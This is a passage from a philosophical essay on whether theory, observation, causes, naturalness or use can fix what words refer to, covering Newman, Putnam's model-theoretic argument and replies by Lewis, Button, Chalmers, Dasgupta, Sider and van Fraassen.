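The objection works because "there is a relation" lets us choose any relation that makes the claim true. We lose that choice if we specify that the relation is acquaintance. "Acquaintance arranges these four people in a ring" is false if A and C also know each other, and we would have to ask them to find out. The claim can be false even if we only partly restrict the relation. For example, "Some relation arranges these four people in a ring and holds only between people who are acquainted" is false if nobody knows D.

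Adding the word "acquainted" to the theory would not be enough, because a permutation changes what that word stands for along with all the others. The claim has content only for someone who already uses the word to mean acquaintance. Newman concluded that Russell must allow that we know directly what it is for two unperceived events to be next to each other in the causal order. This makes the claim about structure informative, but it also means that structure is not all we know. Newman added that if Russell allowed this exception, he would have to explain why we could not know other things directly.

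Russell conceded in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 that what he had written was either false or trivial. He explained that he had always assumed that the world we perceive is continuous in space and time with the rest of the world. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published text of the letter is missing a crucial "not". Newman's objection also applies to the claim that a language model's internal states share a structure with the world, unless one specifies which relations have that structure.

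### When a structure cannot tell its own elements apart

Each permutation of the cat, the mat and the cherry gave the words different values, but not every permutation does this. If we move everyone in the ring of four acquaintances one place round, neighbours remain neighbours, so acquaintance holds between the same pairs of people. A permutation that leaves the value of every symbol unchanged is called a symmetry, or automorphism, of the structure.

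The complex numbers have a well-known symmetry. They are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are real and i is a square root of −1. But −i is also a square root of −1. Let π take a + bi to a − bi, so that it swaps i and −i and leaves every real number in place. It preserves addition. For multiplication, we have

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

If we replace b with −b and d with −d, the right-hand side becomes (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i, which is the image of the original product. So π leaves the values of 0, 1, + and × unchanged. By the proof at the start of this section, any formula true of i under the old interpretation is true of −i under the new one. Here the two interpretations are the same, so i and −i satisfy the same formulas, including second-order ones. When a textbook introduces i as a square root of −1, nothing expressible with 0, 1, + and × determines which root "i" refers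 to.

The only symmetry of the real numbers is the one that leaves every number in place. For example, no symmetry swaps √2 and −√2, because only √2 is the square of a real number. Both are squares of complex numbers, however, and if we assume the axiom of choice, some symmetry of the complex numbers swaps them.

van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives a geometrical example. Nobody can choose a North Pole on a perfectly symmetrical sphere, because no point differs from the others. We can choose one on the Earth because we have other ways to identify a place there.

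The permutation argument works even for structures with no nontrivial symmetry, such as the whole numbers. Any symmetry must keep 0 in place because it is the only number that is not a successor, so it must also keep 1 in place, then 2, and so on. Every whole number also satisfies some formula that no other number satisfies. We can still swap 27 and 28 and reinterpret every symbol to match, so that "27" names 28 and all the truths of arithmetic remain true. This gives a different interpretation, whereas a symmetry would give back the original.

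Symmetry reduces the number of different readings. Four people have 24 permutations, but the ring has eight symmetries, so the permutations produce only three different rings, one for each person who could be opposite A. The cat, mat and cherry example had only the trivial symmetry, so its six permutations gave six different readings.

Adding vocabulary can remove a symmetry. If we add a predicate true of the complex numbers with a positive coefficient of i, then i satisfies it and −i does not. But no new predicate can block the permutation argument, because the permutation reinterprets that predicate too.

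*Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) leaves open whether an example like Putnam's could change the reference of a single word. Symmetry also helps with this question. A permutation does this if it changes what that word refers to and is a symmetry of everything the other words describe. If the language of the complex numbers includes "i" as a name, swapping i and −i changes what "i" refers to and leaves 0, 1, + and × as they were. In arithmetic, no permutation can change only "+", because any permutation that preserves 0 and S leaves every number in place.

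## Putnam's argument that theory and evidence do not fix reference

Nobody who says "cat" is talking about cherries, so something must rule out the shuffled interpretations. In two lectures of the late 1970s, Putnam argued that the sentences people accept and the observations they make are not enough to do this, even together, and that a common view of truth therefore fails.

### A theory that could not be better

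Metaphysical realism, as Putnam called it, holds that the world consists of things that exist whatever anyone thinks, and that one definite relation of reference connects words with them. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) said its most important consequence was that truth does not depend on evidence, so even the best possible theory might be false. For example, we might all be brains in a vat, misled by our experiences about everything outside it. Putnam had been a realist of this kind himself. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, his earlier work tried to show that people with different theories can refer to the same things.

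Today's theories may be false in an ordinary way, because some of their predictions will fail. Putnam instead imagined an ideal theory. It is consistent, complete and simple, it predicts every observation correctly, and the only thing left open is whether it is true. His argument that it must be true has four premises:

1. A consistent theory has a model.
2. We can turn this model into an interpretation about things in the world.
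3. We can make the interpretation agree with every observation.
4. Nothing except theory and observation could make an interpretation the intended one.

If all four hold, the ideal theory is true under an intended interpretation. That is all "true" means, so it makes no sense to suggest that the theory might still be false.

Putnam's argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any consistent first-order theory has a model. The objects in that model may be numbers, so the next step is to construct a model whose objects are the things in the world. Putnam assumed that the world contains infinitely many things and that the ideal theory implies this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* explains, the upward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem then gives a model with exactly as many objects as the world has things. Pairing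 each object with a thing in the world gives an isomorphic model made up of the things themselves. If "electron" was true of certain numbers, it is now true of the things paired with them. If the world has only N things, we start from a model with N objects, provided the theory allows that number.

Newman had used the same kind of pairing against Russell. Putnam's argument requires only a consistent theory, so it casts doubt on whether individual words have a fixed reference and also on the distinction between a true theory and a merely excellent one.

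Matching the sizes assumes that there is a definite number of things in the world. Putnam granted this to the realist for the sake of argument, but he doubted it later in the same address. Suppose the world is a single straight line. On one description, its parts include points, so it has uncountably many parts. Another description uses only segments of rational length, of which there are countably many, and treats points and all other segments as constructions out of these. Putnam thought neither description was uniquely correct.

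### Fixing what people can observe

Under Putnam's 1977 interpretation, "there is a cow in front of me" is true whenever it seems true, but "cow" might refer to distant stars, with "in front of" reinterpreted to match. A realist could fairly object that such an interpretation makes the sentence true without making it about cows.

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, answered this objection with a more careful construction. He called the demand that an interpretation agree with everything observed or measured an operational constraint. To satisfy it, he took the set S of all things and events that humans can observe, drawing its vague boundary generously. He also took a list of observational words, such as "red", "touches" and "push", and assumed a complete and correct record of which of them apply to which members of S. This record contains more than anyone could ever find out, but it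 covers only observable things, so it does not settle whether two molecules touch or whether a speck of dust too small to see is black.

Suppose the ideal theory has a name for every member of S and implies every sentence in the record, including "a ≠ b" whenever "a" and "b" name different members. Any model of the theory then contains an object for each name. We replace each of these objects with the thing that has that name and adjust the predicates to match. In the resulting model, the name for a particular cow refers to that cow, and among observable things "red" is true of exactly the red ones.

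The words for unobservable things can still be interpreted in different ways. Suppose the theory implies that an electron left a visible track in a cloud chamber. "Track" still applies to the track, but "electron" can apply to anything at all, as long as "left" relates one of those things to the track and the rest of the theory comes out true.

Some philosophers of science welcomed this result. Putnam describes a tradition, going back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, on which a theory defines its own theoretical terms, so any model that gets the observational words right is an intended one. The theory then amounts to its Ramsey sentence, in which variables replace the theoretical words, as they replaced the relation symbol in Newman's case. By Newman's reasoning, this sentence conveys little beyond the theory's observable consequences and the number of things there are. Realists disagree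 with Ramsey's followers because they hold that a theory can be false even when its Ramsey sentence is true.

The words for observable things have a fixed reference only because the construction put the things themselves into the model. If we take the evidence to be sensations instead of cows and tracks, the same reasoning leaves the reference of "cat" and "dog" as open as that of "electron". Putnam added that if only theory and present evidence determine what someone means by her words for yesterday's sensations, the reference of those words is open too. He concluded that "one can 'Skolemize' absolutely everything."

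The argument now depends on its last premise, that only theory and observation could single out an interpretation. Putnam defended it by asking what understanding a language could be, on a scientific account of the mind, beyond being able to use it. Using a language consists in accepting some sentences, rejecting others and responding to what one observes. Platonists add a power to grasp concepts directly, and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm added a faculty of referring to external things, but Putnam thought that unexplained faculties were no help. His argument is therefore most difficult for moderate realists, who want truth to be correspondence with the world without crediting the mind with special powers.

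This premise is much less secure than the mathematics. It obviously leaves out the causal connection between cats and people's uses of "cat", though Putnam thought that "causes" would need an interpretation just as much as "cat" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents the argument as a dilemma between two supposedly absurd options: either a theory that passes every conceivable test could be false, or words like "cat" are massively indeterminate. A realist will not find the first option absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Putnam rejected the argument in 2015.

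### Every possible measurement

In his argument about set theory, Putnam supposed that there are countably many measurable quantities and that we know the value of each, as precisely as we like, at every point of space and time with rational coordinates. That is only countably much information, so by the downward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem some countable model agrees with our whole theory and all these measurements.

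An objector might say that evidence includes what people could have measured. Putnam's example is a device that registers, once a minute, whether there is a particle in a small region around its centre. Even if it runs for ever, it makes only countably many reports. But somebody might have moved it r centimetres to one side, and then it would have reported on a different region. Since r can be any real number, there are uncountably many possible reports, and no countable model can contain a separate object for each.

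Putnam replied that we could only know r to within some margin. The facts we could learn have the form "if someone did this, to within such a tolerance, the result would lie in this range with a probability between a and b". If the margins and probabilities are rational numbers, there are countably many such facts, and a countable model can satisfy them all.

This answers the objection if evidence is what people could know. It is less convincing if the device's possible reports are evidence whether or not anyone could tell them apart. Even then, the objection affects only the countable model. The argument about the ideal theory doesn't require countability, since the completeness theorem also holds for languages with uncountably many names.

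Putnam's second reply concerns the words "would have". We could add a predicate to the theory for the relation between an event that did not happen and what would have followed from it. A model will then assign this predicate some relation that makes the theory's claims about unperformed measurements true. Facts about what would have happened can exclude a model only if something has already fixed which relation "would have" expresses.

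### When truth values are open too

This might not trouble a mathematician, because she wants to know which sentences are true, and the countable model makes the same sentences true as the intended one. Putnam expresses her view as "We do not want to have the sets themselves in our hands".

He answered that the axioms people accept must come from their decisions and experience, which are unlikely to produce a complete set of axioms, since no computer program could list such a set. Some sentences will therefore be true in some of the models that fit our theory and false in others. If theory and observation are all that makes a model intended, those sentences have no definite truth value.

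Putnam's example was the axiom V = L, which Gödel introduced in 1938. V is the universe of all sets, and L is the collection of constructible sets, which are built in stages. Each new stage adds only the sets that a formula can pick out from what we already have, whereas the usual picture adds all subsets. The stages are numbered by the ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … to ω, ω + 1 and so on. Counting down from any ordinal always ends after finitely many steps. V = L means that every set appears at some stage. Gödel proved that adding this to the axioms of set theory cannot introduce a contradiction, but he came to think it false, and many set theorists agree.

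An observation might show that V = L is false. Button suggests tossing an ideal random coin once for every whole number and letting s be the set of numbers whose toss lands heads. A random process doesn't guarantee that s is constructible. If it isn't, V = L is false, and a record of the tosses seems to be evidence of this.

Putnam uses a theorem to argue that no record of measurements could count against V = L, the claim that every set is constructible. The theorem states that for any set s of whole numbers, there is a model of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and V = L that contains s and whose whole numbers are the ordinary ones. Since one set of whole numbers can encode countably many measurements, s could be a complete record of every quantity that anyone can measure. If we formalise physics within this set theory, we get a model of V = L that assigns all those quantities their correct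 values.

A model can contain a set s that is not constructible and still satisfy "s is constructible". The model must place s at some stage, but the "ordinal" that numbers this stage is not a real one, because from outside the model one can count down from it for ever. The model does not contain this endless descent, so the sentence "every descending sequence of ordinals is finite" is true in it. A non-standard number satisfies every first-order truth about numbers in much the same way.

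Putnam's proof has two steps:

- One can encode a countable model as a set of whole numbers. The theorem then has the form "for every set s of whole numbers there is a set M of whole numbers such that …", where the rest is about whole numbers only. Joseph Shoenfield had proved that a sentence of this form is true if it is true in L. It is therefore enough to show that the theorem holds in L.
- In L, every s is constructible, so L itself is a model of ZF and V = L that contains s. By the downward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, it has a countable part that contains s and makes the same sentences true. By Gödel's work, this countable model is also in L.

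Gödel might object that the model is not the intended one, but it fits our measurements, and it fits our theory unless we decide to add V ≠ L as an axiom. Putnam argued that a realist cannot settle the matter this way, because she thinks there is a fact about whether V = L that does not depend on our decisions. He held that similar arguments apply to the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. He thought that if we met extraterrestrials with an advanced mathematics that rejected the axiom of choice, it would be wrong to say that they had simply made a mistake.

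### Bays's objection and Button's defence

In *More on Putnam's models*, Bays (2007) defends his earlier claim that this version of the argument rests on a subtle mathematical mistake with philosophical consequences. The second step of the proof applies the downward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem to L, but the theorem applies only to interpretations whose domain is a set, and L has too many members to be one. If the theorem did apply to such collections, we could apply it to the universe of all sets and prove in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out unless ZFC is inconsistent.

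No better proof in ZF is possible, because Putnam's theorem itself implies that ZF is consistent. One can repair the argument by assuming that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number κ so large that the stages of L before κ form a set that is a model of ZF. The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem applies to this set. But if the realist rejects this assumption, Putnam has no proof. If she accepts it, it becomes part of her theory. The assumption may be false in Putnam's model of ZF and V = L, so that model may not meet all her theoretical constraints.

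Button agrees that this is a serious problem for the argument about V = L, but he denies that it affects the others. A theory far weaker than ZFC can prove the completeness theorem, and hence that *if* the realist's theory is consistent, it has a countable model. Putnam doesn't have to prove that it is consistent, because the realist believes that her theory is true and so must accept that it is consistent and has such a model. If she adds "my theory is consistent" to her theory, the same reasoning applies to the enlarged theory, and so on however often she repeats the move.

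The arguments differ in what they ask the realist to grant:

| What the argument produces | Theorems it uses | What the realist must grant |
|---|---|---|
| A countable model of her theory | Completeness | Her theory is consistent |
| A countable part of her intended model | Downward Löwenheim-Skolem | There is an intended model; dependent choice |
| An interpretation about the things in the world that makes an ideal theory true | Completeness, upward Löwenheim-Skolem | The theory is consistent; the world is infinite |
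| Her intended model with the references shuffled | Permutation | There is an intended model |
| A model of V = L that contains any given record of measurements | Downward Löwenheim-Skolem, Shoenfield's theorem | An inaccessible cardinal, or something similar |

The last argument has a further weakness. The completeness and permutation theorems produce strange models whatever the realist adds to her theory, but no theory that includes V ≠ L has a model in which V = L. To answer the argument, she therefore needs only a good reason to accept V ≠ L. Some of the stronger axioms that set theorists study imply V ≠ L, and Luca Bellotti suggests that she may find a reason there. Button leaves open whether this is legitimate, because that depends on what justifies any axiom of set theory.

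A weaker theorem does not need the inaccessible cardinal. We add to ZF and V = L a new name, c, for a set of whole numbers. For each number n, we also add either "n is in c" or "n is not in c", whichever matches the coin tosses. Any finite selection of these sentences has a model if ZF is consistent, because c can stand for a finite set. By compactness, the whole set of sentences then has a model. However, this model may have non-standard numbers, some of which may belong to c.

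A realist who thinks that people mean the ordinary numbers can dismiss such a model. Putnam avoided this reply by requiring his model to have the ordinary numbers, but the realist can make a similar reply about ordinals, since some of the model's ordinals are not genuine whenever s is not constructible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics also make the familiar objection that Putnam relies on the notion of "finite" himself but denies it to his opponents.

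### The mind as a computer

Near the end of this discussion, Putnam turned to cognitive psychology, whose standard model of the mind was a computer. On this model, the brain computes in an inner language, called Mentalese, and uses it to represent the outside world. Mentalese predicates must then have extensions, the sets of outside things they are true of. Putnam combined this with procedural semantics, an idea from artificial intelligence that understanding a symbol consists in having a program for using it. But a program refers only to what is inside the computer. If the program is the brain's whole understanding of Mentalese, he asked, "then how do extensions ever come into the picture at all?"

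Suppose a program has the rule "if K(x) is in memory, add M(x)". Both the condition and the result are states of the memory. The rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood if K is true of cats and M of mammals, but the same holds if K is true of cherries and M of fruit. More rules would exclude the second reading, since cats and cherries differ in many ways. But they would not exclude a reading produced by permuting everything in the world, which changes what K and M are true of and leaves every step of the computation the same.

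Connecting the computer to a camera adds operational constraints. For example, the program might store K(x) whenever a certain signal arrives. But the signal is also inside the computer, so it has the same role as sensations in the earlier argument. Different interpretations can fit every signal that will ever arrive and still differ on which outside things K is true of. Putnam concluded that neither the constraints built into the brain nor those it develops through inquiry would give any predicate of Mentalese a definite extension. If people think in Mentalese, none of their concepts has one either.

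The conclusion assumes that the brain's understanding consists entirely of its program. A psychologist could reply that sense organs connect the brain to cats, and that a description of the program omits this connection. Putnam agreed that a good psychology would describe some Mentalese sentences as effects of devices that convert information from the environment into signals, but he denied that this would settle what the sentences refer to. He ended the passage with "Or so it seems" because he thought the mistake was to suppose that a language could have a complete use and still lack an interpretation.

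## Whether causes, natural properties or use fix reference

The obvious reply to Putnam is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Children learn it when there is a cat to point at, and adults say it when they see a cat on the stairs. On this view, an interpretation that pairs "cat" with cherries is wrong because cherries have almost nothing to do with how people learn or use the word.

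Putnam had helped to develop causal theories of reference for words such as "water", and the American philosopher Saul Kripke had done so for proper names. They argued that a speaker can refer to a thing she cannot describe correctly, because she learned the word from others and intends to use it for the same thing they did. This explains how reference passes from one person to the next, but Putnam pointed out that it assumes somebody could single out the thing in the first place. The British philosopher Gareth Evans held that a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs people express with it. For most people's beliefs about electrons, that source may be a textbook, so Evans had to add that only some kinds of causal chain count. This restriction also matters for language models, whose causal chains run through text.

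Putnam's main objection would apply even to a perfect causal theory of reference. Suppose we add this sentence to our total theory of the world: "'Cat' refers to whatever regularly causes people to say 'cat'." We now pair each cat with its own cherry and reinterpret our words by swapping the two, leaving everything else, including people's utterances, in place. "Cat" becomes true of the chosen cherries, and "causes" now holds between one of these cherries and an utterance exactly when the cat paired with that cherry caused the utterance. By the permutation argument, the added sentence is still true, although "cat" refers to cherries. Putnam concluded that adding a causal theory of reference "is just adding more theory". The causal theory would help only if something had already attached the word "causes" to one definite relation.

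### Obeying a constraint and stating it

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), the American philosopher David Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. The proposal is that "an intended interpretation must conform to C itself", where C is the constraint, not that accepting a theory about causes fixes reference. The shuffled interpretation makes the sentence about causes true, but it breaks the constraint because it assigns cherries to "cat", and cherries do not cause people to say "cat". Similarly, someone who speaks only English does not meet an employer's requirement to speak French by calling English "French".

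Lewis also explained why Putnam's treatment of constraints can seem natural. He thought many words get their reference, roughly, from descriptions in words people already understand. For example, a detective says that one person committed certain murders and calls that person Jack the Ripper. If somebody did commit them, the name refers to that person. The detective can also introduce several names together, such as Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher, by describing how the two are related.

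A problem arises if we introduce the whole vocabulary at once, so that the intended interpretations are those that make our total theory true. Lewis called this view global descriptivism. As in Newman's case, a consistent theory could then be wrong only about how many things there are. Lewis found that incredible and concluded that global descriptivism is false, whereas Putnam accepted both the view and its consequence. Putnam's "just more theory" move assumes global descriptivism, because it treats every proposed constraint as another sentence that an interpretation has to make true.

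Even so, a defender of causes may not be able to win the argument. If she says that a causal constraint gives words definite reference, a challenger can ask how the word "causes" got its own reference. If she appeals to the causal constraint again, she begs the question, and if she appeals to something else, he can ask the same about that. Following the philosopher Michael Devitt, Lewis pointed out that her first answer may still be correct, and that its words may even have definite reference because of the constraint they describe. Similarly, we cannot defend the reliability of memory without relying on memory, but that is no evidence that memory is unreliable.

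The reply shows only that a causal constraint could fix reference. Lewis is confident that some constraint must exist because he is certain that Putnam's conclusion is false.

Lewis thought people fall for the argument for a deeper reason, the view Putnam expressed as "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If speakers made a constraint hold by stipulating it, the stipulation would be something they said or thought, and so it would be more theory. Lewis concluded that reference depends partly on matters that nobody decides. He also saw no reason for Putnam to exempt philosophers who believe in a special mental power of grasping things directly. If holding a cat in one's hands leaves the reference of "cat" open, he asked, why would it be better to have her in the grasp of one's "noetic rays"? The word "grasps" is as open to reinterpretation as "causes" is.

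### Green, grue and eligibility

Lewis defended the possibility of a causal constraint but did not adopt one. He thought causal theories work for many words, but only because speakers' own descriptions mention causes. For instance, someone may believe that beeches are the trees from which her use of "beech" derives. Lewis admitted that such a description is more theory, so he needed something else to exclude the shuffled interpretations.

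Lewis took his constraint from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists though he was not one himself. The constraint concerns the things referred to. Most classes of things are arbitrary collections, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis called a thing or class more eligible to be referred to the more natural it is. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things, and all three are far more eligible than a random assortment. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making our total theory true against assigning eligible referents. Philosophers now call this idea reference magnetism.

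An example shows what eligibility adds. Suppose that all emeralds are green, all sapphires are blue, and there are as many never-observed emeralds as never-observed sapphires. We swap the unobserved emeralds with the unobserved sapphires, leave everything else in place and adjust every word to match. "Emerald" is now true of the observed emeralds and the unobserved sapphires. "Green" is true of the unobserved sapphires and of all green things except the unobserved emeralds. We can call this class green\*, and the new classes for "emerald" and "sapphire" emerald\* and sapphire\*. Green\* resembles the class picked out by "grue", the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue.

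"All emeralds are green" is true on both interpretations, and so is every other sentence that was true before the reinterpretation. Observation cannot decide between them, because they differ only over things that nobody observes. Causes do not obviously help either, because the stones that led people to say "green" were observed, and so belong to the class that each interpretation assigns to the word.

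Lewis would say that green is the better referent because it is more natural. He took the most natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to these. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, suggests as a simple model that we count the connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not", in the shortest definition. A thing is green\* if it is

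(green and not (an emerald and not observed)) or (a sapphire and not observed).

That adds seven connectives to whatever it takes to define green, emeralds, sapphires and observation in the language of physics. Green needs only its own definition. Both interpretations fit our theory equally well, so green is the referent because it is more eligible.

The length of a definition depends on which words are basic. Someone whose basic words were "green\*", "emerald\*" and "sapphire\*" could define green as "(green\* and not (an emerald\* and not observed)) or (a sapphire\* and not observed)", which is exactly as long as the matching definition of green\* in our words. Length is a reason to prefer green only if some properties are basic in nature, whatever words people use. Lewis believed that some are, and that physics tries to discover which.

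Eligibility is balanced against use, so words can still have unnatural referents. "Grue" refers to grue things, because reading it as "green" would make nonsense of what Goodman wrote. Some indeterminacy also remains. Quine asked whether a foreign word that people use when they see rabbits might refer to undetached rabbit parts, and Lewis thought such parts were only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Williams gives a case where eligibility could settle what Newton meant by "mass". His usage fits both rest mass and a quantity that also includes kinetic energy, so something else has to favour rest mass if we want to say that he was talking about mass in today's usual sense.

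### What Lewis believed about words

Many philosophers credit Lewis with the theory that words refer to the most natural things that roughly fit their use. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis never held it. In the account Lewis developed from 1969 onwards, a language depends on conventions about whole sentences. People try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect the same of others. There is no convention to mean London by "London". A grammar assigns values to words only to determine when each sentence may be uttered, and different assignments may do this equally well.

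On Schwarz's reading, naturalness plays a small part in this account. It settles the meaning of sentences too long for anyone to use, and it helps determine what people believe and want. For example, it favours the interpretation on which Mary wants mushroom soup over one on which she wants mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when unobserved. Schwarz doubts that it is needed even there. He also cites a warning near the start of the 1984 paper, where Lewis says he is discussing words on Putnam's terms and that it would be better to start with thought. Lewis often strengthened theories he did not accept.

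Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, gives naturalness a larger but indirect role. Suppose a woman who has seen many green emeralds says "All emeralds are green". It takes more evidence to believe reasonably that all emeralds are grue than that they are all green. Lewis held that we should interpret people as reasonable where we can, so we should take her to believe that emeralds are green, and her words get their meaning from that belief. Weatherson adds that this naturalness cannot be the kind physicists discover, because colours hardly matter to the laws of physics, yet people readily and reasonably generalise about them.

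Williams sees more continuity in Lewis's work. In 1975 Lewis wrote that the right grammar for a population is the best one by our usual standards, such as simplicity, and he worried that these standards were not objective. Once he accepted natural properties, he could measure a theory's simplicity by its length when written in terms of them, as he did for laws of nature. On this reading, eligibility is the simplicity of a theory of meaning. Linguists already prefer simple theories, so this would also explain why their methods are a good guide to what words mean.

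The warnings in the 1984 paper make it very unlikely that Lewis accepted the balance between total theory and eligibility as his last word on language. But the difference between the other readings matters for Putnam's problem. Definite beliefs and definite conventions about sentences are not enough to exclude permutations like Putnam's, which preserve truth values in every possible situation. On Schwarz's reading, Lewis did not mind this. Weatherson's route from reasonable belief to sentences does not by itself exclude such permutations. A preference for the simplest theory of meaning might, because a theory on which "cat" refers to cats is shorter than one that first applies a permutation.

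Chalmers objects to the idea itself. He distinguishes between naturalness that matters because of how speakers understand a word and naturalness that matters whatever they think. *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* argues that Lewis had good reasons to treat causes as part of speakers' understanding, because causes matter for some words and not others, and people's judgements about cases show when they do. But the same is true of naturalness, which seems to matter a great deal for "mass", less for "weight" and less again for "Canberra". People who learn the facts about fool's gold judge for themselves that it is not gold.

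If naturalness could overrule such judgements, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Chalmers thinks we have no reason to believe this. If naturalness never overrules them, it can only break ties. It might then need to fix the reference of just one word, "natural", and descriptions containing that word could fix the reference of the others. Chalmers calls this view "aesthetically pleasing" but odd.

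He agrees that something outside speakers' theories must help to fix reference, since Newman's objection would otherwise apply. He also points out that Lewis's account leaves open the prior question of what makes it true that someone associates a given description with a word. He suggests that the pattern of inferences people make with a word determines which description they associate with it, that conscious experience determines what basic concepts such as colour concepts refer to, and that naturalness or norms of reasoning settle what remains.

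The "Europe" example is a good reason to reject the strongest form of reference magnetism. It does not affect the emerald example, where both interpretations fit everything speakers accept, so we need a tie-breaker.

### Correspondences are cheap

Suppose Lewis is right about which relation between words and things best balances truth and naturalness, and he calls this relation "reference". In a January 2026 draft, the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta argues that this does not solve the problem, because there are many correspondences between words and things, all with equal standing, and Lewis's definition of reference does not show that one of them is the correct one.

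The starred classes illustrate the difficulty. We can define a property of classes, shmaturalness, that stands to naturalness as green\* stands to green. We can then define a second correspondence, shmeference, which balances truth against shmaturalness as reference balances truth against naturalness. The definition of reference implies that "green" refers to green things, but the definition of shmeference implies just as directly that "green" shmefers to green\* things.

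Whether a theory counts as true can depend on the choice of correspondence. The claim "Emeralds that nobody ever observes are blue" is false if "emerald" stands for emeralds, but true if "emerald" stands for emeralds\* and the other words keep their usual meanings. A realist wants to say that the claim is simply false. Lewis's definition lets her say that it is false under the correspondence he calls reference, but she still lacks a reason why this correspondence, rather than another, decides whether the claim gets the world right.

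Lewis's answer to Putnam does not remove this objection, because someone who raises it can accept that the word "reference" picks out Lewis's relation and that interpretations must really conform to it. A causal theory of reference faces the same objection, since for any causal correspondence we can define another that replaces causation with a rearranged relation.

Ted Sider, who shares Lewis's belief in natural properties, had already answered a related argument that Dasgupta published in 2018. That argument concerned the claim that scientists should look for simple generalisations about natural properties. Dasgupta replied that there is also a relation, "shmould", on which scientists shmould look for simple generalisations about shmatural ones. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, thinks it is too quick to dismiss this as a change of subject because nobody asked what scientists shmould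 do. The members of some society might become more confident, with every black raven they see, that the next raven will not be black, and say that this is what they mean by "reasonable". If we can reply only that we mean something else, our own standard looks arbitrary.

Sider answers that a sentence fails to be objective only if some alternative meaning would serve the same purpose, is at least as natural, and gives the sentence a different truth value. Whether a drink with apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass is a martini does not seem to be an objective question, even if English usage settles it, because we could easily have used "martini" more narrowly for much the same purpose, and the narrower meaning would have been no less natural. But suppose there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium other than that atom, yet the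 question is still objective because that meaning is much less natural than the real one. Similarly, "shmould" is far less natural than "should", so the possibility of using it instead does not make claims about what we should do any less objective.

The same reply can be given for reference. Shmeference is much less natural than reference, so by Sider's standard its existence does not make the choice between them arbitrary. But that standard relies on naturalness, so Dasgupta can define "shmobjective" in terms of shmaturalness, and then claims about shmeference, rather than reference, are shmobjective. Sider foresees this and says that the realist needs only a consistent position from which she can reasonably remain unconvinced, and does not have to convince Dasgupta or even someone undecided.

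Lewis defended a causal theorist in much the same way, but he had a stronger case because Putnam's argument led to a conclusion that nobody could believe. It was therefore reasonable to reject the argument without an answer that would satisfy Putnam. Dasgupta's argument does not force anyone to say that "cat" refers to cherries. One can accept it and explain our preference for reference over shmeference by human habits and interests, as Goodman explained why people generalise about green and not grue. This means giving up the claim that the preference is correct independently of us. For realists like Sider that is a serious loss, and his reply shows how they can avoid it, but it gives other people no reason to agree with them.

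### Putnam's solution: understanding as use

Putnam also looked to human practice, and he thought the puzzle arose from a bad picture of it. In that picture, we first describe how people understand a language by the procedures they follow in using it. We then imagine the language's possible models as existing independently of any description, and ask which one the language is about. Putnam thought this question could have only "crazy solutions", and that "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can."

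Putnam drew his alternative from intuitionism, a school of mathematics that explains the meaning of a statement by what would count as proving it, and from the British philosopher Michael Dummett, who generalised the idea. On this view, to understand a sentence is to know how to verify it. For an intuitionist, to say that a certain model exists is to say that one can carry out a construction and prove that it has certain properties. Every object therefore comes with a description, so we never have to work out which words apply to a model given without one. Putnam adopted only this account of understanding and kept ordinary set theory and logic, which most intuitionists reject.

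This account let Putnam give an answer that had seemed too easy. In one model, "cat" is true of dogs and "dog" of cats, with all other words adjusted to match. This is not the intended model, because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. A metaphysical realist who says this must explain what fixes the reference of the words she has just used. Putnam thinks we already understand those words, since understanding them consists in knowing how to use and verify sentences that contain them. He describes models as constructions within our theories that "have names from birth".

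Putnam's view gives up metaphysical realism, because if we understand sentences through what would verify them, it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory might be false. Putnam also accepted that some facts are "soft", in that they depend partly on the speakers and their interests. Whether V = L may be one of them. He compared this to special relativity, in which whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference. He added that several versions of the world can be true while others are false, and that statements about earthquakes can be true even if some rational species has no concept of an earthquake.

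Lewis called this position feigned realism, because its holder speaks exactly as realists do but does not intend to say something that is true only if the world is one way rather than another. Putnam himself raised another difficulty. A mathematical proof is permanent and concerns a single statement, whereas scientific evidence comes in degrees, later evidence can outweigh it, and it usually bears on whole theories. So it is much less clear what procedure someone has mastered when she understands "There are electrons" than when she understands "7 is prime". Putnam's "evolving network" of procedures is a fair description of scientific practice, but it does not yet explain what any one sentence means. He later gave up this view of truth as well.

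### Speaking one's own language

Van Fraassen holds that "cat" refers to cats for speakers of English, and that we can say so without a theory of verification. Putnam asks us to pick a model and map its objects to the things in the world. Van Fraassen replies that if we cannot describe these things, we cannot specify such a mapping. If we can describe them, we can also tell right mappings from wrong ones, since a mapping that does not assign the cats to "cat" is wrong.

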